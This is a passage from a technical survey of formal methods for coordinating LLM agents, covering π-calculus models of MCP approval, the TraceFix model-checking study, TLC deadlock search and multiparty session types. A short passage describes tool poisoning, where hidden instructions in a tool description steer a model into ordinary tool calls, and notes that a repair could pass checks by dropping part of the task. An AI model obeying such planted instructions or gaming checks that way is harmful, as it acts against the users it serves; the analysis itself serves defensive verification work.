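After a rejection, *T* is still waiting for a call. A simple deadlock check would report this, although an idle server is normal, so the developer has to mark it as an acceptable final state. The τ steps are also needed, because a π-calculus choice can depend on which partner is ready. If the two answers used separate channels and had no τ before them, a build agent that listened only for "yes" would force the reviewer agent to approve.

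If a timeout lets *B* give up waiting for *d*, *R* can be left trying to send on *k* with nobody to receive. In the basic π-calculus a sender waits for its receiver, so *R* is stuck. A real reviewer agent would send its message and carry on, so the model should put the answer in a queue.

In every run of this system, *run* with release 8 comes after a "yes" for release 8. In practice, the developer agent can still change the code after the approval, which is the release team's privilege leak. The model cannot show this leak because it does not represent the code. To include it, the developer adds a process for the repository, which holds a hash, a short fingerprint of the current code. In one run of the new model, *R* reads hash *h*₁ and approves, the developer agent writes *h*₂, and *T* deploys *h*₂. The original property still holds, because release 8 had its approval, but the property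 "the tool deploys only a hash that the reviewer agent approved" fails.

MCP's own confirmation mechanism has the same interval. According to the Model Context Protocol's release post, a tool that needs a user's confirmation returns a request for input, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The code can change between the two calls, so the server has to record exactly what the user confirmed and check that it still matches when the second call arrives.

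### Schlapbach's calculus for two protocols

In March 2026, Schlapbach wrote two whole protocols as π-calculus processes. One is MCP. The other is Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework in which a dialogue system reads descriptions of services and can then use services that were not in its training data. An SGD service offers intents, which are goals such as booking a flight, and each intent has slots to fill, such as the origin and the date. Schlapbach writes an intent as

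$$\mathrm{Intent}\langle n,d,R,O,t\rangle,$$

with a name, a description, required slots, optional slots and a flag *t* for transactions that need the user's approval. An MCP tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of its arguments. When the arguments *p* are in order, the rules let the two run like this:

$$\mathrm{Intent}\xrightarrow{\;\mathit{invoke}(n,p)\;}\mathrm{Execute}\xrightarrow{\;\mathit{execute}\;}\mathrm{Result}$$

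$$\mathrm{Tool}\xrightarrow{\;\mathit{call}(n,p)\;}\mathrm{Validate}\xrightarrow{\;\tau\;}\mathrm{Execute}\xrightarrow{\;\mathit{execute}\;}\mathrm{Result}$$

A mapping Φ translates SGD into MCP. It turns each intent into a tool with the same name and description, turns the slots into a schema, and leaves results and errors unchanged. The flag *t* is lost because it has no counterpart in the schema.

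Schlapbach's main theorem is that every SGD process is strongly bisimilar to its translation. In strong bisimulation, each process must match every step of the other with exactly one step of its own, and the two steps must have equivalent labels. *Invoke* counts as equivalent to *call*, and *execute* to *execute*. The only SGD action equivalent to τ is collecting a slot.

The proof does not meet this definition. When the intent takes its *invoke* step, the tool matches it with *call*, so the intent becomes Execute and the tool becomes Validate. Execute can then only take the step *execute*, while Validate can only take τ, and these labels are not equivalent. The proof counts *call* followed by τ as a single match. Neither process had a different step available, so no strong bisimulation exists between an intent and its tool under these rules.

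The natural fix is weak bisimulation, which lets a process take any number of silent steps before and after the matching one. That would allow for the validation step, but the theorem would need a new proof, and that proof would also fail under the rules as written. An SGD intent checks only that the required slots are present, while MCP's validation also checks types and permitted values. In one of Schlapbach's examples, a flight's origin must be ZRH, JFK or LHR. If the origin is "XYZ", the intent still executes, but the tool returns an error. The definitions also have two gaps. Φ translates Execute into a term called ToolCall, but the paper gives no transition rule for ToolCall, so the translated process can never run. Φ also has no translation for the SGD term that collects a slot.

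These faults look repairable. If SGD also checked values and ToolCall had a rule, a weak bisimulation might hold. That result would still be weaker than the original claim, because weak bisimulation ignores endless silent loops. It treats a tool that could repeat its validation forever as equivalent to one that validates once, so it would not rule out a livelock made of silent steps.

Approval is a more serious problem for anyone using the result for safety. The SGD rule for transactions requires approval for execution, but the MCP rule does not. Both steps are labelled *execute*, so the comparison does not detect the difference. A developer could conclude from the theorem that an intent that requires approval behaves just like its translation, a tool that requires none.

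### The reverse mapping and MCP+

Schlapbach does discuss the lost flag when describing the translation from MCP back to SGD. This reverse mapping is partial, because MCP's readable data and prompt templates have no SGD counterpart. It is also lossy, because an intent translated to MCP and back has a question mark in place of *t*. Schlapbach concludes that MCP lacks a machine-readable mark for transactions, structured recovery from errors, declared dependencies between tools, and a formal procedure for human approval.

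Schlapbach's claim about the mark is too strong. MCP has had read-only and destructive hints since its March 2025 revision, so the November 2025 specification that Schlapbach cites includes them. They are missing from the calculus because its Tool term has only three fields. Schlapbach's example is an unmarked tool that permanently deletes a user account. Under MCP's defaults, a client should assume that such a tool writes and may destroy data, which is the cautious reading Schlapbach wants. But a proof cannot rely on the hints, because a server may set them wrongly and no hint marks a call as needing approval. The narrower claim that MCP lacks a marking clients can rely on is well supported.

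To close the gaps, Schlapbach proposes an extension called MCP+, based on five principles. Descriptions must explain parameters instead of repeating their names, with a minimum share of informative words. Tools must declare their side effects and whether they need approval, and list their expected errors with a recovery for each. They must also provide a short summary for agents choosing a tool and name the tools that must run before them. Schlapbach claims that MCP+ and SGD are fully equivalent and that translating in either direction and back changes nothing.

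That claim fails on the same example. In MCP+, the side effect of the account-deleting tool is "delete". SGD's flag has only two values, so the tool becomes an intent with *t* = true, and translating it back gives "write". MCP+ also keeps the readable data and prompt templates that have no SGD counterpart, so some MCP+ processes cannot have an SGD equivalent.

Some of the results do not depend on the equivalence, including the proof that a tool that writes never executes before approval. A similar argument shows that a tool with a declared dependency runs only after the tool it depends on has finished. These proofs hold for the terms, but they apply to a server only if its code follows the same steps. They also do not prevent the release team's leak, because the approval covers the call's arguments, here the number 8, and the code that the number refers to can still change.

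Another theorem is meant to rule out tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. Its proof treats descriptions as text that an agent can display but not execute. But language models follow instructions in the text they read, as the Model Context Protocol's post on annotations notes. A poisoned description can therefore work without being executed, by leading the model to make ordinary tool calls.

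The paper's calculus covers one agent and one server, and the paper doesn't analyse deadlocks or races. Schlapbach leaves four things to future work: deadlock freedom among several agents, model checking, tool definitions that change at runtime, and checking the proofs with a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows, so it would have rejected the match between one step and two.

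### µACP and MPAC

Other researchers have designed new agent protocols with formal models or explicit state machines from the start. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) reduces communication between agents on very small devices to four verbs: PING checks that another agent is reachable, TELL gives information, ASK requests it, and OBSERVE subscribes to events. Mallick and Chebolu compare their calculus with FIPA-ACL, an older agent language with more than 20 kinds of message. A FIPA request, for example, becomes an ASK followed by a TELL that reports the action as done.

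They prove by hand that if a FIPA protocol has finitely many states and conversations nest only to a fixed depth, every observable trace (sequence of visible messages) has a counterpart in the µACP version. The inclusion runs only one way, so the µACP version may have traces that the original lacks, including unsafe ones. A bisimulation would have ruled out these extra traces. Without one, a safety property proved for the FIPA protocol does not automatically hold for its translation.

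Mallick and Chebolu also checked parts of µACP by machine. They wrote its rules in TLA+, leaving out the content of messages but keeping counters for memory, bandwidth and energy. They used the model checker TLC to check that the counters never fall below zero, that messages keep the right format, and that messages to working agents eventually arrive. TLC explored between one and ten million states for systems of three to seven agents, with lost and duplicated messages, and found no violation. Each run took less than 100 seconds, but the number of states grew by a factor of about 1.8 with each added agent, and their fitted formula gives about 6.6 billion states for 20 agents. In Coq, a proof assistant, they proved that the counters stay non-negative for executions of any length and that agents using µACP to agree on a value never choose two different ones, even if some crash. The Coq proofs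 do not cover the translation from FIPA.

Qian and colleagues' protocol, MPAC, is for agents that belong to different owners. It has 21 message types and three state machines with tables of permitted transitions. An agent announces what it intends to change before it acts, and a coordinator puts all changes into a single order, so a formal model has far fewer interleavings to cover. When an agent finishes a change, it sends a commit message with hashes of the affected files before and after the change. The coordinator rejects a commit based on an outdated version.

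In MPAC's stricter mode, an agent proposes an operation, receives authorization, carries it out and then sends the commit. If the operation is a deployment and the coordinator compares hashes only at the commit, it will detect that the code changed after approval, but the release will already be public. To prevent this, the deploy tool would have to compare the hashes before it releases the code.

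The three state machines also have to work together. An announced intent can expire, an operation can be waiting for authorization, and an unresolved conflict can freeze the files it concerns. Each table may be correct on its own while a combination causes problems, such as when an intent expires just before the coordinator authorizes its operation. Qian and colleagues wrote 122 tests for their Python implementation and 101 for the TypeScript one, but tests cover only some of these combinations. A model checker that runs the three machines side by side can check every combination, within the limits of a finite model.

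## Finding deadlocks with a model checker

Deadlock is the easiest ordering fault to search for automatically because the search doesn't need a description of what the agents are meant to achieve. A model checker only has to look for a state in which some agent is unfinished and no agent can take a step. The model of the release team's two locks is small enough to search by hand.

### Two locks and 13 states

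The developer agent takes the repository lock, then the build-server lock, and then releases both. The build agent takes the locks in the opposite order and also releases both at the end. In PlusCal, a program-like notation that translates into TLA+, the developer agent's part is:

```
process developer = "dev"
begin
  D1: await repo = "free";   repo := "dev";
  D2: await server = "free"; server := "dev";
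  D3: repo := "free";        server := "free";
end process;
```

Each label, such as D1, marks one step that no other agent can interrupt. The online tutorial Learn TLA+ explains that "await" blocks the process until its condition is true. The build agent's process is the same, except that it takes the server first.

Each agent passes through four positions: 0 (no lock yet), 1 (first lock), 2 (both locks) and 3 (finished). Two agents therefore have 16 combined positions, which we can write as (developer, build). Three of these, (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), are impossible because two agents would have to hold the same lock. The other 13 are all reachable. In two of the 13, nobody can take a step: (3,3), where both agents have finished, and (1,1), which is the deadlock. The shortest trace to the deadlock has two steps:

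1. From (0,0), the developer agent takes the repository lock, which leads to (1,0).
2. The build agent takes the build-server lock, which leads to (1,1). Each agent now needs the lock that the other holds.

The same thing happens if the build agent moves first. Only two complete runs avoid the deadlock, and in both, one agent finishes before the other starts.

The usual repair is a fixed lock order. If both agents take the repository lock first, they can never both be in the middle of their work, so (1,1) becomes impossible too. That leaves 12 reachable states, and (3,3) is the only one without a next step. The two remaining runs are the ones that succeeded before, so the repair removes no parallel work in this example.

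As with the philosophers' forks, agents can avoid deadlock over any number of locks by numbering the locks and taking them in increasing order. A deadlock would require a circle of agents, each waiting for a lock held by the next. Because each agent waits only for a lock with a higher number than any it holds, the numbers would have to rise all the way around the circle and return to the starting number, which is impossible.

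Fixed orders also seem to waste less time than random delays. Both prevented deadlock when Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but five philosophers ate a combined 0.733 meals per time step with a fixed order and 0.275 with random delays.

The argument covers only locks. Suppose the developer agent keeps the repository lock while it waits for a review, and the reviewer agent needs that lock to read the code. The two agents will deadlock whatever the lock order, because the developer is waiting for a message.

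### How TLC finds the shortest trace

TLC, the model checker for TLA+, does the same search mechanically. Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe its original design. TLC keeps a set of all the states it has seen and a queue of those whose next steps it has not yet examined. It takes a state from the front of the queue, works out every possible next state, checks the new ones against the properties and puts them at the back. This is breadth-first search: TLC examines every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. If it tries the developer agent's step first each time, the search for the two locks goes like this:

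| State taken from the queue | New states found |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0) and (0,1) |
| (1,0) | (2,0) and (1,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,2) |
| (2,0) | (3,0) |
| (1,1) | None, so TLC reports a deadlock |

TLC stops here, having found seven of the 13 states. It has stored a pointer from each state to its predecessor, so it can follow the pointers from (1,1) to (1,0) to (0,0) and print the path in forward order. No shorter path to a deadlock can exist, because TLC would have reached that deadlock earlier. Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC uses one worker thread. Several workers search faster, but one may reach a state by a longer path before another finds the shorter one.

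To save space, TLC stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each seen state instead of the state itself. If two states share a fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already seen and never explores it. In a search of 7.7 million states, the chance of any such collision is about 1.6 in a million, assuming that fingerprints behave like random numbers.

TLC treats any state without a next step as a deadlock, which would include (3,3). The PlusCal translator therefore adds a clause that lets the system repeat its last state once every process has finished, as the translated program *two threads* shows. The clause doesn't apply if one agent is still waiting after the others have finished, so TLC reports that case as a deadlock.

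But TLC does not report a deadlock if two agents are stuck and a third can still move. If the reviewer agent checks its inbox in an endless loop, the state (1,1) always has a next step, so TLC misses the deadlock between the other two. Adding a safety property, such as "the developer agent and the build agent never wait for each other's locks at the same time", lets TLC catch it.

*SyncPlan* (2026) describes a system that checks for such circles during the run. At every time step, it draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a circle, the system requests a new plan from a coordinator. This finds a stuck pair even while other agents keep working, but only after the pair is stuck. A model checker can find the same circle before anyone runs the agents.

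### From a task description to a checked protocol

Few developers of agent systems know TLA+, and writing a model by hand takes time. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the protocol, then uses TLC to find its mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 received a description of each task in ordinary language, which named the participants, shared resources, channels and tools, but not the order in which agents should take locks or exchange messages. The system then works in five stages.

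1. The model writes a topology, a structured file that lists the agents, the locks, any counters for limited supplies, and the one-way message channels with the labels each may carry. A validator rejects errors such as a channel that leads to an undeclared agent.
2. The model writes a PlusCal body for each agent, made of steps that send, receive, acquire and release. An "either/or" statement represents a decision by a language model, and TLC explores both branches.
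3. The translator turns the PlusCal into TLA+, and TLC searches for violations.
4. If TLC finds one, the model receives the counterexample and edits the bodies, leaving the topology as it was. TLC then checks again.
5. After a successful check, TraceFix copies each body word for word into that agent's instructions, and a monitor uses the topology to check the agents' messages and locks during the run.

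Because the language model writes each agent's body separately, the bodies may not fit together. Multiparty session types avoid this by deriving every agent's part from one global protocol. TraceFix instead uses TLC to detect mismatches by checking four main properties.

| Property | What a violation would look like in the release team |
|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two agents hold the repository lock at once |
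| Deadlock freedom | The developer agent and the build agent each wait for the other's lock |
| No orphan locks | The build agent finishes without releasing the build server |
| Drained channels | Every agent has finished, but a review request is still unread |

None of these properties requires the agents to do any work. A protocol in which every agent stops immediately would satisfy all four, so a repair could in principle pass the check by removing part of the task. Xia and colleagues accordingly describe their scope as correct coordination, not correct results.

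### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios, each in easy, medium and hard versions, with three to seven agents. The scenarios include a software release pipeline, a pharmaceutical laboratory and the dining philosophers. Of the 48 protocols, 30 (62.5%) passed TLC at the first attempt. The other 18 passed after at most four repairs, 11 of them after only one. Fourteen of the 16 easy protocols passed at the first attempt, compared with four of the 16 hard ones.

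The 18 tasks took 29 repair attempts in total. Twenty were for deadlocks, five for checks that timed out, three for PlusCal syntax errors, and one for an unread message.

None of the nine tasks that used only locks needed a repair. The shared-codebase and research-paper scenarios have the same numbers of agents, locks and states at every level, so they are probably the same problem with different names and not independent tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers at the first attempt by giving the forks a fixed order. Several other models often deadlocked when Hasan and BusiReddyGari had them act as the philosophers without such a rule. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that writing one rule for all the agents is easier than having them find compatible plans separately.

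The problems came from messages, and 12 of the 13 hard tasks with message channels needed at least one repair. Two patterns account for 13 of the 20 deadlocks.

In seven of them, an agent decided which message to wait for before it knew which one was coming. Suppose the build agent's program first chooses whether to wait for an approval or a rejection, and then waits in a separate step. If it chooses approval and the reviewer agent rejects the release, the build agent waits forever. The fault is that the program lets the build agent make a choice that only the reviewer agent should make. Choosing and receiving in a single step fixes this, because the build agent can then only take a branch whose message has arrived.

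In the other six, an agent that served several others stopped too early. It was written to handle a fixed number of messages, but a failed tool call made one of its partners send an extra one.

### A deadlock after 97 steps

Task 3H, the hard version of a report-writing scenario, shows the second pattern at full size. Four researchers each write part of a survey paper, a data analyst supplies figures, a reviewer asks for revisions, and an editor-in-chief puts the paper together. The seven agents share six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock in the first version and returned a trace of 97 steps, which ends as follows:

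1. The data analyst handles one request from each researcher and finishes.
2. The reviewer tells the fourth researcher to revise.
3. The researcher sends the data analyst a new request and waits for figures that will never come.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised text, and the editor-in-chief waits for the reviewer's approval.

An ordinary test would miss this fault if every researcher's first draft passed, or if the revision came while the data analyst was still working. The editor-in-chief waits for the reviewer, who waits for the researcher, who waits for an agent that has already finished, so the waiting agents don't form a cycle. A search for cycles, like the one in *SyncPlan*, would miss the fault unless it also looked for agents waiting on finished ones.

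The first repair made the data analyst accept requests from any researcher in any order, and stop only when all four had reported being done. The reviewer had a similar fault, because it counted approvals and stopped when it had enough. The second repair replaced the count with a separate "done" signal from each researcher. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues call TLC's traces minimal, but they ran TLC with 12 workers, so a shorter path to this deadlock may exist. This probably matters little if a language model is doing the repair, but a person reading the trace would benefit from rerunning the check with one worker.

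### Growing state spaces and queue bounds

The shared-codebase tasks have close to 8ⁿ states for *n* agents, so each extra agent multiplies the search by about eight. There are 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. The check with seven agents took 57 seconds. At the same speed, ten agents would take about eight hours, and twelve about three weeks.

Xia and colleagues report that TLC finished every task in under 60 seconds, and half of them in under one second. All three checks that took more than 30 seconds had at least 2.1 million states, so size clearly matters once it is large, although Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time does not follow the number of states. Yu and colleagues needed 7.5 hours to check 12 million states of a Compaq computer's memory protocol on a 1999 workstation. Their work found about two dozen errors in the specification,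 two of which were also in the hardware design. TLC can keep its data on disk, which makes much longer checks possible. *TLC Model Checker*, an online guide, mentions one that ran for several weeks.

Message queues add further states, so Xia and colleagues limit each channel to three messages by default. Such a limit can be written as a constraint or as an invariant. Yu and colleagues' example uses a constraint, so TLC does not search beyond a state whose queue is too long, and it misses any faults beyond that point. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state, so TLC reports an overlong queue as an error. Xia and colleagues say they use invariants, which is safer because a protocol that passes never has more than three messages waiting in any channel of the model.

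It would also make their test of the limit uninformative. They rechecked five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven messages, allowing 300 seconds for each check, and four tasks passed every time. But if no channel ever holds a fourth message, a higher limit adds no states, and the result was certain in advance. Elsewhere they write that lowering the limit helped some slow checks finish. For a protocol that passes, a constraint would have this effect but an invariant would not. The number of states at each limit would show which they used, because it would not change under an invariant.

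The fifth task, 11H, in which seven agents share factory workstations, timed out at all three limits. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that TLC verified every task in under 60 seconds, since the default limit was among the three. Xia and colleagues explain that some hard tasks need a lower limit or simpler retry rules. The version of 11H that passed was therefore probably reduced, and the 100% final pass rate includes at least one task that TLC has not fully searched under the default settings. Xia and colleagues describe the five tasks as the hard ones with the most channels, but they left out a document-writing task with 24 channels, more than any other task.

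Each of these checks also covers only a fixed number of agents. A protocol that doesn't deadlock with three developers may deadlock with four, for example if the reviewer agent stops after three "done" signals. TLC would have to check the larger team separately.

### Running the checked protocols

Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks under four arrangements to see whether checking helps real agents. In the monitored arrangement, agents follow the checked bodies in their instructions, and the monitor rejects any coordination step that uses an undeclared channel, lock or label. In the mediated arrangement, a stricter program carries out all lock and channel operations for the agents. In the prompt-only arrangement, agents have the same tools and instructions as in the monitored one, but the software checks only that a tool exists. In the chat-only arrangement, agents share a chat room and have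 no locks or channels.

There were 3,456 runs in total, across two OpenAI models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions. The table covers the stronger model, GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that hit a resource in use | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
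| Monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93 s |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 136 s |
| Mediated | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 125 s |
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% | 229 s |

The monitor rejected 1,354 steps, about three per run, and no agent in the monitored runs used a lock that another agent held. But 38 of those runs stalled, because the monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps that TLC checked. It checks only whether the topology allows each step. Suppose TLC has approved a protocol in which the release team's agents both take the repository lock first. The topology records only that both agents may use both locks. If the build agent takes the build server lock first anyway, the monitor accepts the step, and the team can reach the same deadlock as before. A monitor that tracked each agent's place in its program could reject the step. Some of the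 38 runs may have been livelocks, which TraceFix does not check for.

The mediator had the fewest stalls, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. Xia and colleagues attribute the unmet objectives to unexpected tool failures. When a compilation fails, for instance, the mediator has no path for the new situation and leaves the objective unfinished, whereas a freer agent can try another way. A run can avoid deadlock without achieving much. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* reports an extreme case: Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes with five philosophers, but none of its philosophers ever ate.

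With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediated arrangements and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol for the smaller drop. But the prompt-only agents had instructions from the same protocol, so the difference between them and the monitored agents must come from enforcement. The weaker model also made more invalid attempts, and the monitor rejected 2,350 of them.

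Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 per task, and each monitored run then cost about $0.19. A single agent that did all the work in sequence cost about $0.10 per run and took 304 seconds instead of 93. A single agent also cannot deadlock with another agent, so it may be the better solution for a task that runs only a few times and isn't urgent. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that another option is to give each agent its own copy of the shared files, though this does not work for a laboratory instrument or a build server with limited capacity.

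### Checked and unchecked versions compared

Xia and colleagues also measured the effect of the repairs separately from that of the arrangement. For 15 tasks, they ran two versions of each protocol in the monitored arrangement, one that had failed the TLC check and one that had passed. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the versions that failed and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with those that passed. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The advantage was larger when the experimenters injected faults, which fits the TLC results, since many of the deadlocks it found arose only when an agent had to retry.

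This is the best evidence that the checking itself helps, because the models, tools and monitor stayed the same. The nine runs of each version all used the same protocol, so the 270 runs amount to 15 comparisons and the result is less precise than the number of runs suggests. The benefit was clear in tasks where TLC had found a deadlock, but mixed where the check had only timed out. In those cases TLC had not shown that the first version was faulty, and Xia and colleagues had sometimes made it checkable by removing branches and retries. They accept that such a repair can remove behaviour the task needed, and that the guarantee then covers only the simplified model.

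Their detailed example, Task 6H, fits the argument less well than it first appears. Several developers add features to the same code, and the first version has almost the same deadlock as the release team. A developer holds the repository and waits for the build server, while the build agent holds the build server and waits for the repository. The repair made each agent release its lock without ever requesting the other's, rather than imposing a lock order. In the two-lock model this removes all waiting, but another agent can now change the code between a developer's edit and the build, so a repair like this needs a separate check for races. The first version also had a reviewer that left after three approvals.

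The repaired version met all its objectives at every fault level. The first version also met them all without faults, but only 79.2% with one injected fault and 70.8% with two. Neither version deadlocked or livelocked in any of its nine runs, so the deadlock that TLC found cannot explain the gap. The gap more likely arose because the repaired instructions also included explicit steps for retrying after a failure, which would matter only when something failed. Nine runs without a deadlock are still compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 30%, so they do not show that the first version was safe.

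### Livelocks that pass the check

TraceFix's check would miss the release team's livelock, in which both agents keep releasing their first lock and starting again. TLC finds no deadlock because every unfinished state has a next step, and the model also satisfies the other three properties.

Checking the liveness property "both agents eventually finish" would find this loop. The TraceFix protocols include weak fairness, an optional PlusCal condition requiring any agent that stays able to move to eventually move. Weak fairness would not exclude the loop, because both agents keep moving.

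Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness because in many agent systems a reviewer may reject work any number of times, and a check that required every run to end would reject a protocol that the developer considers correct. This is a good reason not to require termination in every case, but a developer can still check a weaker property, such as "if the reviewer agent eventually approves, the release eventually goes out". TLC can then still find a loop that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decisions.

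Liveness checks take more computation than safety checks because TLC has to look for endless loops instead of single bad states, and it searches a larger graph that combines the system's states with the progress of the property. The counterexample it finds may not be the shortest, according to TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*. For the two locks, it is simpler to add a counter for how often each agent gives up. "No agent gives up more than three times" is a safety property, so an ordinary breadth-first search would find the violation.

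## Deriving each agent's program from one global protocol

Most of the deadlocks TLC found in Xia and colleagues' protocols arose because a language model had written each agent's program separately and the programs were incompatible. A developer can instead write the whole conversation once, naming the sender and receiver of every message, and have software derive each agent's part. Each send then has a matching receive, because both come from the same line of the global text. Session types use the derived parts to check programs people have written, while choreographic programming generates the programs.

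### From two parties to several

With two parties, describing one side is enough. The build agent's and the reviewer agent's types for an approval are mirror images, or duals, and the type checker only has to confirm this.

Duality does not extend to three parties. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) gives the example of two buyers who pool their money for an expensive book. The first buyer sends the title to the seller, the seller quotes a price to both buyers, the first buyer tells the second how much they can contribute, and the second accepts or declines. Three two-party types, one for each pair, would cover every message but not the order of messages across pairs, so the second buyer could answer the seller before receiving the first buyer's offer.

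Honda and colleagues therefore describe the whole conversation, which they call a session, in one global type. In their notation, *p* → *q* : ⟨*U*⟩ means that *p* sends *q* a value of type *U*, and *p* → *q* : {…} means that *p* chooses one of the listed labels and sends it to *q*. Let *B* be the build agent, *R* the reviewer agent and *T* the deploy tool. Without the channel numbers that the full notation includes, the release team's exchange is

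$$G = B\to R:\langle\text{Release}\rangle.\;R\to B:\{\text{approve}: B\to T:\{\text{deploy}:\text{end}\},\;\;\text{reject}:\text{end}\}.$$

A local type describes the same session from one party's side. Projection, written *G*↾*p*, derives the local type of party *p* by going through the global type and applying these rules:

1. If *p* sends a value, write a send. If *p* receives it, write a receive. If *p* does neither, skip it.
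2. If *p* makes a choice, write ⊕ followed by *p*'s projection of each branch. If *p* receives the choice, write & instead.
3. If *p* neither makes nor receives a choice, project every branch onto *p*. If all the results are identical, use that result. Otherwise the projection is undefined.

For the two agents this gives

$$G{\upharpoonright}B = R\,!\langle\text{Release}\rangle.\;R\,\&\{\text{approve}: T\oplus\{\text{deploy}:\text{end}\},\;\text{reject}:\text{end}\}$$

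$$G{\upharpoonright}R = B\,?\langle\text{Release}\rangle.\;B\oplus\{\text{approve}:\text{end},\;\text{reject}:\text{end}\}.$$

The deploy tool takes no part in the reviewer agent's choice, so rule 3 applies to it. Its projection is *B*&{deploy: end} in the first branch and "end" in the second. These differ, so *G* cannot be projected onto the tool. The tool cannot determine whether to wait for a command or stop.

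The obvious repair is for the build agent to tell the tool the outcome either way:

$$G' = B\to R:\langle\text{Release}\rangle.\;R\to B:\{\text{approve}: B\to T:\{\text{deploy}:\text{end}\},\;\;\text{reject}: B\to T:\{\text{skip}:\text{end}\}\}.$$

The original rule rejects this too, because *B*&{deploy: end} and *B*&{skip: end} are not identical. Later versions of the theory merge them. *FTMPST* (2022) allows two projections that wait for a label from the same sender to have different branches, as long as any label in both leads to the same continuation. The tool's type is then *B*&{deploy: end, skip: end}, and the tool learns the outcome from the label. Even with the more permissive merging rule in *Less is More Revisited* (2024), some global types cannot be projected onto all of their parties.

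### Impossible protocols and false alarms

Projection can fail even when the protocol is sound. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) describes an arbiter that tells one of two candidates that it has won an election. If the loser then has to notify the winner, no set of programs can follow the protocol, because nobody has told the loser that it lost. If the winner notifies the loser instead, the programs are easy to write. Yet every multiparty session type system that Stutz and D'Osualdo knew of also rejected this version, because the arbiter's first message goes to a different receiver in each branch. The failed projection of the release protocol *G* is arguably another false alarm, since a deploy tool that runs as a server can wait for a call that never comes.

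Stutz and D'Osualdo give a projection method that, for a large class of protocols, fails only if no set of local programs could implement the protocol. The main requirement on these protocols is that at each choice, the same party sends in every branch and sends something different in each. They prove that without this requirement, no algorithm can always decide whether a projection exists.

Once projection succeeds, a type checker compares each party's program with its local type. Honda and colleagues set out to prove that programs that pass this check never receive a message of the wrong type and always follow the global type. In a later paper also called *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone (2025) found a flaw in the proof while formalising the theory in the proof assistant Coq. In their counterexample, *p* chooses a branch and tells *q*. In one branch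 *q* then sends a value to *r*, and in the other *p* sends it. Because the parties share message queues, *r* can read *p*'s value before *q* has read *p*'s choice, an order the global type does not allow. The program still finishes correctly, but the proof requires the types to match the program at every step, and here they do not. Tirore and colleagues added a restriction on global types and proved the repaired theory in Coq. Most later systems give each pair of parties its own queues, so this counterexample does not affect them.

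### Deadlocks between sessions

Honda and colleagues' result on deadlock applies only to what they call simple programs, in which no process mixes the steps of two sessions. Suppose the developer agent and the build agent have two sessions open. In one, the build agent sends a test report, and in the other, the developer agent sends build settings. If the developer agent waits for the report before sending the settings, and the build agent waits for the settings before sending the report, both wait forever, even though each program matches its type in both sessions. *Contrasting Deadlock-Free Session Processes* (Jaramillo and Pérez, 2025) gives a program of this shape that passes an ordinary session type checker.

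Putting both messages into one global type prevents the problem, because one of them then has to come first. This is harder when the sessions use different standards. For example, a build agent may have to finish an A2A task before it can answer an MCP server's request for input. No global type covers both conversations unless a developer writes one.

Stricter type systems can rule out such deadlocks without a shared global type. Some, derived from linear logic, let two parallel processes share only one session. The connections then form a tree, so the processes cannot wait for each other in a circle. This rule also rejects some safe programs, such as dining philosophers who pick up their forks in a fixed order, because the philosophers and forks are connected in a circle. Other type systems assign priorities to messages, much as developers number locks, and accept circular connections if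 the priorities are consistent. Dardha and Pérez showed that programs without loops that only a priority system accepts can be rewritten, with more steps in parallel, into a form that the tree rule accepts.

### ZipperGen

A type checker cannot analyze a language model the way it analyzes a programmer's code. Bollig, Függer and Nowak avoid this problem in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) by generating the code around the model. Their Python system, ZipperGen, turns one global workflow into a program for each participant and calls the language model only at fixed points within these programs.

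A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications. Each participant has a vertical line, its lifeline, with its steps in order from top to bottom, and an arrow between two lifelines represents a message. One chart shows one execution, so a workflow with decisions corresponds to a set of charts. Developers write workflows as text, using this grammar:

$$\begin{aligned}P ::=\;& \varepsilon \;\mid\; \text{msg } A(x)\to B(y) \;\mid\; \text{act } A: y=f(x) \;\mid\; P_1;P_2\\ &\mid\; \text{if } c@B \text{ then } P_1 \text{ else } P_2 \;\mid\; \text{while } c@B \text{ do } P_1 \text{ exit } P_2\end{aligned}$$

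Here ε means do nothing, "msg" sends a message, "act" performs an action, and a semicolon puts two workflows in sequence. An action may be a call to a language model, a tool call or a decision by a person. Actions are opaque, meaning that the theory specifies only the types of their inputs and outputs. Each decision belongs to one agent, and *c*@*B* is a condition that *B* alone evaluates, using its own variables.

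The release team's exchange could be written like this:

```
msg Build(release) -> Reviewer(release)
act Reviewer: ok = review(release)
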